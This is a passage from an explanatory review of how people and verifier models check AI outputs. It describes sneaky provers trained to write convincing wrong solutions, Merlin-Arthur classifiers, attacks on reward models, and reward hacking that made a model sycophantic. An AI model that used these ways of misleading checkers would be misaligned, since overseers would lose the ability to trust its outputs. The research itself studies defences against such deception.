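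They still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophic mistakes. Their classifier was small and had learned little from the rewrites, and they had updated it only once while collecting them. With frequent updates, familiar tricks would have stopped working and contractors would have had to find new ones, as happened in the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues. The team also thought they should have rewarded contractors for finding the most flagrant failures, because their instructions had led contractors towards borderline cases.

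### Attackers who adapt after training

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that a defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts to the defence. This is a reason to give more weight to Redwood's measurements than to accuracy on old rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. Redwood's contractors could see the classifier's score as they adjusted each passage, but they were not experts and used one kind of tool.

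The obvious response is to train repeatedly against new attacks. This worked better on larger models in FAR.AI's experiments, but KataGo remained vulnerable after it. The method resembles the inner search used by Mądry and colleagues, except that the attacker is slower and can change more of the input. It requires many attacks, which people produce slowly. A program can attack every image in every batch, whereas a person took about 26 minutes to produce each successful passage in Redwood's final test.

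### People who check reasons or judge arguments

So far, people have attacked models and supplied correct labels. In other human-in-the-loop training methods, people examine how a model reached its answer. These methods have a different purpose from adversarial training.

One such method is explanatory interactive learning, in which a model shows a person its prediction and an explanation, and the person can correct either. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) describes several versions. One, called CAIPI, uses separate software to estimate which parts of an input influenced a prediction and displays them. In another, an expert reviews predictions that are far from the correct answer, along with the rules behind them, and supplies reasons for better answers. The model then trains again with those reasons.

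Suppose the expense model approves a claim mainly because the receipt carries a hotel chain's logo. A clerk who sees this can say that the logo is irrelevant. If retraining makes the model ignore logos, an employee can no longer get a false claim approved by pasting one in. Checking the model's reasons could therefore remove a weakness that nobody had exploited yet, which training on known attacks would miss.

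Process supervision applies a similar idea to written reasoning. People mark each step of a model's solution as right or wrong, and developers train the model to produce steps that would get good marks. When checking an expense claim, the model might match a taxi ride to the right receipt but convert the fare at the wrong exchange rate. If the claim was valid anyway, a reward based only on the final decision might not penalize this error, but a person marking the steps could catch it.

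In debate, people judge exchanges between models, and a model is rewarded for winning. The opponent looks for failures, as in adversarial training, but it looks for them in the model's argument and usually doesn't alter the question. Training against such an opponent can prepare a model for objections to its reasoning without showing it manipulated inputs, such as a doctored receipt.

| Training | Who searches for failures | Over which inputs | Who supplies the correct label | How many examples | What earns a reward |
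|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | A program that follows gradients | Small changes to training inputs | The original dataset | A new attack for each input in every batch | The right answer on the worst input found |
| People write attacks | Writers, sometimes with software | Anything they can write for the task | The writer, with other people confirming it | About 163,000 in *Adversarial NLI*, including failed attempts; about 6,400 written or rewritten by people at Redwood | The right answer on the attacks |
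| People check reasons or steps | Usually nobody; a program may pick out likely errors | Mostly ordinary training inputs | The person checking, who may also correct the reason | As many reasons or steps as people have time to read | Answers and reasons that pass the check |
| People judge exchanges | An opposing model | Possible arguments about ordinary questions | No separate label; the judge's verdict takes its place | One verdict per exchange, with model judges supplying many of them | Winning the verdict |

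Of these methods, only checking a model's reasons and judging exchanges train it to make its decisions checkable. Standard adversarial training and human-written attacks reward the right answer, however the model reaches it. For *Adversarial NLI*, the people who wrote the attacks also explained why they thought each one had worked, but the models learned from the labels, not the explanations.

The methods can be combined. Developers could have people write doctored questions and then hold debates about them, or have people mark the steps of a model's reasoning on attacked inputs. Training a checker on deceptive arguments is also a form of adversarial training, in which the checker is the model under attack.

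### Does checking steps make a model harder to attack?

According to Wondimu and colleagues, a "fundamental assumption" of research on interactive machine learning is that explaining models to people and keeping those people involved makes the models less vulnerable. But much of the work they cite to support this assumption has a different aim. For example, one program displays the parts of a neural network that an attack activates or suppresses. This could help a developer understand the attack, but the model is no more robust until the developer changes something.

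They also suggest that users can prevent attacks by validating inputs and intermediate results as the model learns, but this works only for attacks people can see. Users would accept the altered panda photograph, and the same tampering can also make the model's explanation look normal.

Another method in the review tolerates mistakes by the person giving feedback. The program proposes a model, and the user either accepts it or points out an error. The program can still learn if the user is right more than half the time, even if an adversary chooses the user's other responses. But a deceptive prover might present an error so well that the user is usually wrong about it, and the guarantee would not cover that case. It also does not cover altered inputs to the finished model.

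None of the experiments described so far tested whether having people check steps during training makes the resulting model more robust. Such a test would train one model with human corrections to its steps and a comparable model with the same amount of human effort in another form, such as corrections to its answers or written attacks, and then have attackers try to fool both. In the closest experiment, Kenton and colleagues asked a solver for numbered steps, but a model did the judging and nobody attacked the questions.

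Adversarial training and checkable decisions could still depend on each other. Ziegler divides AI safety into two parts. Developers first need a way to tell whether an output is good, which is the purpose of methods such as debate. They also need a system that almost never fails in use, when checking every output that carefully would take too many resources. Adversarial training addresses the second part and assumes the first is solved.

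Redwood could do this because an ordinary reader can usually recognise an injury. The researchers still needed people to label every attack. Ziegler pointed out that if a program could reliably tell whether an altered passage still contained an injury, it should have been used as the classifier.

On harder tasks, people may not be able to supply those labels. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of a trained model's wrong answers to reading questions. If Redwood's contractors had missed injuries at that rate, adversarial training would have taught the classifier to let most of them through.

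## Can a checker be trained to withstand deception?

One response to unreliable labels is to train the checker too, by exposing it to misleading arguments until it stops accepting them.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a game between two neural networks. The prover argues for "yes" on every question, whether or not that is correct. The verifier, which is weaker, reads the prover's message and tries to answer correctly. In the expense system, the prover would argue for approving every claim. When a claim is valid, both networks do best if it is approved, so training pushes the prover towards useful evidence. Training on invalid claims pushes it towards whatever misleads the verifier.

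For a question x, a message z and a correct answer y, training minimises these costs:

verifier's cost = −log p(y | x, z)

prover's cost = −log p(yes | x, z)

Here p is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer. If the verifier assigns 90% probability to "yes" when the claim is invalid, its loss is 2.3 and the prover's is 0.1.

Unlike debate, this game has no opponent to expose errors, so the verifier has to learn a way of checking that works without one.

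### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether the verifier learns to check anything depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the players see the question. They wanted a version in which every equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change alone, is a complete and sound way of checking.

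Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first. If its messages differ between valid and invalid claims, the verifier can learn to tell them apart and reject the invalid ones, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. If half the claims are valid, the verifier can then only give each one a 50% chance of being valid, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. Informative messages might let the verifier give valid claims 99% and invalid ones 1%, which would raise that loss to 2.3. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of publishing so much that people can't tell what is true.

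If the verifier commits first, the prover has to meet a fixed standard. For example, the verifier might approve a claim only when the prover points to a receipt with the right amount and date. The prover's best response is to point to such a receipt if one exists, and if none exists, no message will get the claim approved. Anil and colleagues proved that if a complete and sound way of checking exists, the equilibria under this order are exactly the complete and sound ways of checking. The verifier also has to commit before it sees the question, because otherwise it can choose a strategy that always gives the right answer to that one question without checking anything.

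If both players commit to their strategies at the same time, a complete and sound method is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome where the verifier ignores the prover and the prover has no reason to send anything useful. Anil and colleagues used this version in their experiments because it is easier to compute, then tested whether the resulting verifiers were sound.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that the guarantee depends on the existence of a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. If even the best verifier makes occasional mistakes, an equilibrium of the same game may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium. They repaired the theory by scoring both players on their worst questions instead of their average, but worst-case performance is much harder to learn from a limited set of examples.

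### Two tasks with evidence that nobody could forge

Anil and colleagues tried the game on two small tasks. In one, the prover saw a single bit, 0 or 1, and sent one of 16 symbols. It could not send the symbol "1" when the bit was 0, so that symbol proved the bit was 1. In the other, each picture contained a small plus sign in one of two colours, and the verifier had to recognise the colour. It could look at only part of the picture, and the prover told it where to look.

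A verifier can score well in training by detecting a pattern in the prover's messages that goes with wrong answers. To rule this out, the researchers froze each verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover against it and by optimising messages without a prover. Verifiers trained in the game scored at least 0.99 out of 1 under these attacks. Verifiers accepted every wrong answer if they had been trained with a prover that always helped them.

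In the picture task, the prover learned to send the location of the plus when its colour favoured "yes", and otherwise the location of the most convincing other patch. The verifier looked at that other patch and rejected it. Both attacks were adaptive, which makes the result stronger, but each task contained evidence that the prover could not fake, and written arguments rarely contain such evidence.

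### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues ran the main early test on language models. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. For a problem x and a written solution z, let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. The solution that the helpful prover writes is h(x). Their formal conditions are:

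- **Completeness:** for every x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π in the family H and every x, if c(x, π(x)) = 0, then v(x, π(x)) = 0.

H contains only provers of the same general type as the helpful one, so a more capable model or a person could still deceive a verifier that is sound in this sense. The experiment was meant only to approximate these conditions.

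One language model played two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the sneaky prover tried to write wrong ones that it would accept. Kirchner and colleagues call the procedure checkability training. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. The solutions came from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, and half of them were correct.
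2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and the verifier scored how convincing the solution was.
3. They put some of the new solutions into the verifier's training data and started again from the original models.

Because the models restarted each time, a later verifier could be more robust only because it had trained on different solutions.

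The reward combined correctness with the verifier's score. The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and V′ is a solution's score minus the average for its batch. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The reward was:

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role
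- −1, if V′ is zero or below

Suppose four solutions score 5, 3, 1 and −1, so that V′ is 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the first solution is correct. The solutions earn 3, −1, −1 and −1 in the helpful role, and −3, 1, −1 and −1 in the sneaky role. A correct solution with a below-average score earns −1 even in the helpful role, which pushes the helpful prover to write solutions that the verifier can follow.

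The researchers also tried a reward that counted the verifier's score only when the helpful prover's solution was correct or the sneaky prover's was incorrect. It worked less well. They suspect that the two provers soon settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise a style without checking the mathematics. With this reward, a very small classifier could tell the provers apart throughout training, whereas with the original reward its accuracy was close to chance by the last round. Redwood's injury classifier may have learned a similar shortcut from its contractors' style of attack.

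### Attacks on the trained verifier

As training went on, the sneaky prover needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. This did not prove that the verifier had improved, because the two provers shared parameters and the helpful role might have held the sneaky one back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers solely in the sneaky role and set them against the verifier from each round.

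Each of these attackers used either one of the two rewards already described or simply the verifier's score. An attack with one of the rewards already described succeeded when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as well on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attack with only the verifier's score as its reward succeeded when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The outcome depended on how much computing power had gone into the verifier's initial training compared with the prover's.

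| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers became weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust from round to round |

A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. When the verifier is as capable as the prover, its mistakes may be easier for the sneaky prover to predict. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

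The result at 1/100 is encouraging, partly because the verifier had trained against only one of the three rewards. This is some evidence that training against one kind of deceptive prover prepares a checker for others, though all the attackers started from the same model and learned in similar ways.

However, an attacker with more computing power could continue past the 8,000 steps. An attack also had to work on average, so a prover that fooled the verifier on one problem in ten would have counted as a failed attack, even though a real attacker may need only one wrongly approved claim. Like Redwood's timings, these results measure how much work an attack takes, not the soundness error.

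### What people noticed in 45 seconds

In most proposals, the final checker is a person. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether training a model to satisfy a small verifier also makes its solutions more legible to people. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements.

Training a model only to get the right final answer made its solutions harder to judge. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. By contrast, over successive rounds of checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

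People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Only ten people took part, with a time limit of one minute instead of 45 seconds. Because they saw the rounds in order over a month, practice could have hidden part of the decline, or fatigue could have caused some of it.

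The mistakes did become subtler. An early sneaky solution to a problem about a lemonade stall speculated about why the seller had gone into business. A later one dealt with a problem in which two flatmates wanted to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covered 400 square feet per gallon. The solution added up the rooms correctly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, which made each person's share $100 instead of $75.

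Skills the prover learns against the small verifier therefore seem to carry over to people. Its honest solutions become easier for them to check, while errors that get past the verifier become harder for them to see. The verifier trains on new examples of these errors in every round, but people get no such practice. People who check a deployed helpful prover benefit as long as it stays helpful, but if later training or an attacker pushes it towards the sneaky role, they face a model that has practised hiding mistakes in clear prose. Hammond and Adam-Day warn more generally that these games train a powerful prover partly to mislead, which could lead to the manipulation of people.

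One result supports checking solutions in small pieces. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of a solution still got a very low rating, so GPT-4 could still detect a flaw. A checker that looked at every portion might catch errors that a hurried reader of the whole solution would miss, though it would be useful only if it did not raise too many false alarms.

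The experiment covered a single set of fairly easy problems with known answers, and no attack used the verifier's parameters. The formal soundness condition applies to every question in the domain, but the tests used only ordinary, unaltered ones. An altered question would reach both the prover and the verifier, so it might mislead both.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover wrote checkable solutions but was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

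Part of the problem may be that the model works out its answer in the same text that the verifier reads to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these two uses by letting one model solve the task by any method and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader.

Kim and Lee tested this with three models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and its parameters then stay fixed. A translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the solver's final answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier trains on both kinds of text.

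This removed almost all of the tax. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the solver with its translator got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original prover-verifier game got only 22.3%. That gap is much larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of a translator. Kim and Lee point out that their baseline had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

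They did not test legibility on people. They observed that the translator's text became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second of the two rounds than in the first. They did not attack the finished verifier with separately trained provers.

A translator also makes the verifier's soundness more important. When the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps the solver's answer has to argue for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky translator does. Kim and Lee's reward counters this during training by penalising highly convincing accounts of the solver's wrong answers, but that requires an answer key. In use there is no answer key, so only the verifier can catch a wrong answer that is argued well.

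### Adversarial training for the checker

Kirchner and colleagues note that their method "can be viewed as adversarial training on the verifier". The sneaky prover corresponds to the inner search in Mądry and colleagues' formula, but it searches for the most misleading solution instead of the most damaging change to an image. Training the verifier on these solutions corresponds to the outer update.

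This narrows the dispute between supporters of checkable decisions and supporters of training on attacks. Both can accept that some part of the system has to train on attacks but still disagree about which part. Supporters of checking can argue that confirming a clear solution is easier than finding one, so the same amount of attack training should make a verifier more robust than a solver. Critics can answer that the verifier still learns only from the attacks that the search finds. Kirchner and colleagues did not train a solver on altered problems for comparison, so their experiment can't show which approach works better.

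Their method also needs an answer key to label the attacks. This is a serious restriction for the reward models used in RLHF, because many of the requests they handle have no single right answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the key with a second reward model. They trained a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the other scores badly. Once a response scores above a set threshold on the target, the attacker earns

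R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the other model's score, and λ is usually greater than 1. The idea is that a response on which the two models disagree strongly is probably bad.

According to human judges, the attack succeeded against three leading reward models, in 100% of cases for the one with 27 billion parameters, 83% for the one with 70 billion and 79% for the one with 340 billion. The word-swapping program TextFooler succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases. The reward models had crude weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the request, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation.

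Bukharin and colleagues then trained their own, smaller reward models on about 1,000 such attacks along with ordinary data. They paired each attack with an ordinary response and automatically labelled the ordinary one as better. After two rounds, the same attack method no longer worked. RLHF with the new reward models kept improving the chatbot for two to three times as many steps as usual. The whole process used about three times as much computing power as standard RLHF.

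Adding more than about 1,000 attack examples lowered performance, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. The search also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly, which is again the weakness of a group whose members share a flaw. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit and limit. Chatbots trained with attack-hardened reward models changed less from their starting versions, and a model acting as judge preferred their answers. Raising the adversarial training from medium to high strength made no significant difference to those preferences.

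Developers can also train a separate detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used one model to search for responses that exploit a fixed reward model. A second model, the auditor, learned to recognise these responses from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others, and a checker needs this kind of transfer to work against unfamiliar provers. But exploitation also transferred, as a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) without being rewarded for it.

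### Checking one step or asking a question

These verifiers and reward models score a whole solution or response, but proposals for small checks need a checker that can judge a single step. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a checker, called a critic, against a "sneaky generator" that replaced one correct step in a mathematical solution with a wrong one. The critic then had to say whether the step was correct. If the critic spotted the error, it earned 1 and the generator earned −1; otherwise the rewards were reversed.

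To confirm that an altered step was wrong without asking a person, the researchers had another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They used the pair only if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

Over training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a collection of human-labelled reasoning steps, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on a similar collection. The critic learned more when it and the generator were evenly matched. The first generator was too weak to challenge the critic, so for the second round the researchers paired an improved generator with the older critic.

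Both players began as copies of the same model, and the critic still learned, whereas equal ability seems to have stopped Kirchner and colleagues' verifier from learning. But the two studies' measurements differ, because Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures show how well the critic finds ordinary mistakes, not how long it would hold out against a new attacker. The generator also changed only one step at a time, which would not prepare a critic for the taxi ride claimed in both March and April, where no single step looks wrong.

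A verifier may also do better if it can question the prover, as in classical interactive proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day compared several arrangements on a programming task, including debate and Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which have one helpful and one unhelpful prover. GPT-4o played the provers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether a program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. The verifier improved most when it could exchange several messages with one prover, or with two that could not communicate with each other. Its accuracy was then about 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone.

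Some of that advantage arose because a problem in the training procedure made the lone verifier reject too many programs. Correcting this raised its average accuracy considerably. The researchers also ran the verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs it misjudged every time, as a rough measure of its worst-case performance. Most of the interactive arrangements did better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the correction improved all of them further.

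Hammond and Adam-Day's theory also includes a version of the game in which a third player chooses the questions on which the prover and verifier do worst. The verifier would then train against input attacks, since it would face the most difficult inputs as well as the most misleading arguments. The researchers would still need to know the correct answer to every question the third player chose. They did not include this player in their experiments, so nobody optimised the buggy programs to fool the verifier.

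## Does what people check determine the decision?

Even a checker that withstands deception may be checking something that didn't determine the decision. If the expense model approves a claim because of a hotel chain's logo but cites receipt 4, the clerk can check the receipt correctly and still not notice that pasting in the logo would get a bad claim approved.

It is harmless for people to check evidence that didn't determine the decision if that evidence proves the answer by itself. The verifier in an interactive proof doesn't need to know how the prover found its answer, and in Kim and Lee's system the verifier reads an account that a translator wrote after the solver had finished. But receipts prove only part of a claim. For the rest, the clerk has to trust that the model read the claim sensibly, and the cited receipt is evidence of that only if it influenced the approval.

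### Explanations added afterwards

Some methods, including the well-known LIME and SHAP, explain a model's answers after training. They run the model on many artificial variations of an input and estimate which features affected the answer. The model does not use this explanation to produce its answer, so the explanation can identify the wrong features.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier researchers deliberately made classifiers' explanations disagree with their decisions. Some built classifiers that behaved differently on real data than on the artificial variations LIME and SHAP use to produce explanations, so those explanations were misleading. Others penalised a classifier during training whenever its explanation differed from one they had chosen in advance. A company could use either method to hide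 discrimination from an auditor.

A stricter design gives the final step only the evidence people check. One model selects a few features of the input, and a second model decides from those alone. In the expense system, the first model would pass on a few cut-outs from the claim. If none of them shows the logo, the second model cannot respond to it directly. However, the logo can still influence which cut-outs the first model selects, and that choice can signal the answer to the second model.

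### Boats, islands and a hidden code

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture, so neither helps to tell the two kinds apart. A network called Merlin receives the whole picture and sends one piece of it to a second network, Arthur, which classifies the picture from that piece.

If training rewards both networks, Merlin and Arthur, for correct answers, they can develop a code in which Merlin sends a piece of sea for a boat and a piece of sky for an island. Arthur is then always right, so high accuracy does not reveal that people can't check how the decision was made. A person who inspects the evidence for a boat sees only a patch of water and cannot see how Merlin recognised the boat.

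The Merlin-Arthur classifier adds an adversary, Morgana, which also selects a piece of the picture but tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur does not know who sent a piece and may answer "don't know". This breaks the code in four steps:

1. Morgana sends a piece of sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
2. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" when it receives only sea or sky.
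3. Merlin can no longer get correct answers by sending sea or sky.
4. Merlin learns to send pieces of the boat or island itself, which Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class.

Completeness is the share of pictures that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's pieces. Soundness is the share for which Morgana fails to make Arthur choose a wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success here. Developers can measure both on test data.

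The researchers also tried to hide a bias. Using census records, they trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin send one of 12 features about each person, and penalised Merlin for sending the person's sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate without being sent anyone's sex. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

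Marital status and family relationship had been removed from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. Otherwise, Merlin could have used them to convey a person's sex to Arthur. The method pushes Merlin towards informative evidence, but people still have to recognise what that evidence stands for.

### What the min-max theorem guarantees

Let c(x) be the true class of a picture x, either 1 or −1. Merlin sends the piece M(x), Morgana sends M̂(x), and A is Arthur's answer, with 0 for "don't know". Arthur fails on the pictures in the set

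E = {x : A(M(x)) ≠ c(x) or A(M̂(x)) = −c(x)}

These are the pictures for which Merlin cannot get the right class from Arthur or Morgana can get the wrong one. With Merlin's strategy fixed, the failure rate is

ε = min_A max_M̂ P(x ∈ E)

Here Arthur uses the strategy that fails least often against the best possible Morgana.

The theorem concerns the precision of Merlin's pieces. A piece's precision is the probability that a random picture containing it belongs to the same class as the picture Merlin took it from. If both classes are equally common, a precision of 0.5 means the piece is uninformative, and a precision of 1 means it settles the class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that there is a set of pictures D′, with

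P(x ∈ D′) ≥ 1 − ε,

on which Merlin's pieces have a precision of exactly 1. In words, if Arthur rarely fails, people can set aside a small share of the pictures and find that Merlin's evidence fully determines the class of the rest.

To see why, let D′ contain every picture on which Arthur succeeds. Suppose one of them shows a boat, and Merlin convinces Arthur of this by sending him a piece of the picture. If an island picture in D′ contained the same piece, Morgana could send it to Arthur and make him answer "boat". Arthur would then fail on the island picture, so it could not be in D′.

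### Fish and fruit

The pictures set aside can matter a great deal. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Six of the pictures | The seventh picture |
|---|---|---|
| First | One fish each | All six fruits |
| Second | One fruit each | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever it can, and Arthur accepts these as proof. This works for the 12 pictures that show a single item. It fails for the two crowded ones, a failure rate of 2/14, or 1/7. For example, a picture of six fruits belongs to the first class but contains no fish for Merlin to send.

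But every fish appears in one picture from each class. Someone who sees only the trout learns nothing about the class, so the trout's precision is 0.5. Without the two crowded pictures, the trout appears only in the first class and its precision is 1. The theorem holds, but each piece of evidence is uninformative on the full collection. With 99 fish and 99 fruits arranged in the same way, the failure rate would be only 1%, and each item would still be uninformative.

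Wäldchen and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric feature correlation. It occurs when a group of features is spread over many examples of one class but concentrated in a few examples of the other. They measure it with a number, κ. Six pictures in the first class contain fish, and the trout appears in one of them, a fraction of 1/6. Only one picture in the second class contains fish, and the trout appears in it, a fraction of 1. Dividing 1 by 1/6 gives κ = 6.

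A second theorem covers the whole collection and allows all three networks to play imperfectly:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

The error rates ε_c and ε_s are the shortfalls in completeness and soundness for whichever class does worse. The number α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on pictures containing a piece that would convince Arthur, and B measures how unequal the class sizes are.

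In the fish-and-fruit example, both error rates are 1/7 and both α and B are 1, so the theorem guarantees a precision of only 36%. If κ were 1, the same error rates would guarantee 71%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on κ, which is hard to calculate for complex data. κ can't exceed the number of features in a single picture, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, a picture with d pixels has about 2ᵈ features.

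Merlin and Arthur might find it too difficult to exploit such patterns. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, proved that finding the least informative evidence that still meets given completeness and soundness targets is NP-hard. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no fast method can do this for every dataset. Wäldchen cautions that this does not rule out deceptive evidence. Finding it could still be easy in a particular dataset, because the proof concerns only the hardest cases.

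### A test on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their second theorem on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset that Irving and colleagues used for debate. They trained classifiers to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s, and varied how many pixels Merlin and Morgana could reveal.

The theorem's lower limit on precision, calculated by assuming moderate κ and α, stayed below the measured precision in every setup. The limit was close to the measured value when the players could reveal many pixels and far too low when they could reveal very few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. In one example, 13 pictures contained the piece that Merlin had selected from a 4, and all of them showed 4s. The researchers could measure precision directly because small pieces of such simple pictures recur, which happens much less often in photographs.

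### Why the guarantee does not cover altered inputs

In the theory, the deceptive prover, Morgana, can show Arthur only pieces taken from the picture, so she can choose a misleading patch of sky but cannot paint a boat on the horizon. An outsider who retouches a receipt can change the picture itself, and Arthur, like the judge in the digit debates, would treat the altered evidence as genuine.

The error rates don't cover this attack either, because they describe pictures from the original collection. An attacker who makes new pictures can fill them with whatever Arthur accepts. Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness to adversarial robustness, reasoning that hiding parts of an object should not convince a classifier that it is something else. That describes resistance to selective evidence, so the altered panda photograph would need a separate test.

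### Attacks on named concepts

Pixels are also hard for people to check. A concept bottleneck model bases its decision on concepts that people have named. Its first part scores an image for each concept, such as whether a bird has a black wing or a curved beak, and its second part predicts the species from those scores alone. A birdwatcher can check the listed concepts against the photograph.

The words a person reads may not determine the prediction, because the model predicts from the scores behind them. The model might display "black wing" for scores of both 0.6 and 0.9, and it can learn during training to use the difference to pass other information to the part that makes the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) treats this problem, known as concept leakage, separately from weakness to altered inputs.

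In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) altered images so that the model stopped detecting concepts but still predicted the same class. The table shows the share of targeted concepts they erased. For the knee X-rays, where concepts have numerical values, it shows the share they changed by a large amount.

| Images | Both parts trained together | Concept part trained first | With adversarial training |
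|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 44% | 18% |
| Birds | 66% | 56% | 23% |
| Knee X-rays | 62% | 54% | 1% |

Someone who checked only the predicted class would not notice the attack. A doctor who relied on the concepts might see severe bone spurs reported in a knee that had none, alongside an unchanged disease grade, and might recommend unnecessary treatment. The explanation can therefore be attacked separately from the prediction. The defence that worked was adversarial training of the part of the model that recognises concepts.

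Attackers can also use the concepts to change the final answer. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies models that first recognise attributes and then use a probabilistic circuit, a transparent model of how attributes and classes occur together. Chen and Zhao proved that an altered image can change the final probabilities by no more than it changes the attribute probabilities. A checkable last step of this kind therefore adds no weakness, but attackers can still fool the attribute recogniser, which is an ordinary neural network.

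Chen and Zhao then used the attributes to correct errors. In their example, a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash. If an attack makes the model predict blue instead of red, the three attributes match no sign exactly but are still closest to no-entry, so the new method counts them towards that class. If every two classes differ in at least d attributes, the method can tolerate up to (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down.

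This was tested on images of five handwritten digits, which the model had to add up. The allowed combinations were chosen so that any two classes differed in all five digits. When strong attacks targeted one digit, the earlier method's accuracy fell below 40%, while the new method's stayed above 80%. Both were over 99% accurate on unaltered images.

This is some of the best evidence that deciding from checkable parts can protect against altered inputs, but the protection comes from redundancy that the researchers built into the data, whereas real classes may differ in only one attribute. On traffic signs, an attack on one attribute also disturbed others because the model had learned shortcuts, such as inferring from a sign's diamond shape that it was white. Adversarial training reduced this effect. The attacks aimed to make the model misread attributes, and an attacker who aimed directly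 for a wrong final answer might do better.

Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about concept bottlenecks. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to differences in what researchers attacked and measured. They used an image generator to make pictures of birds and compared a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier built on the same network. The concept model was more robust when an attack adjusted the numbers from which the generator produces a picture, but the ordinary classifier was more robust when an attack changed the generator's concepts, such as a wing colour.

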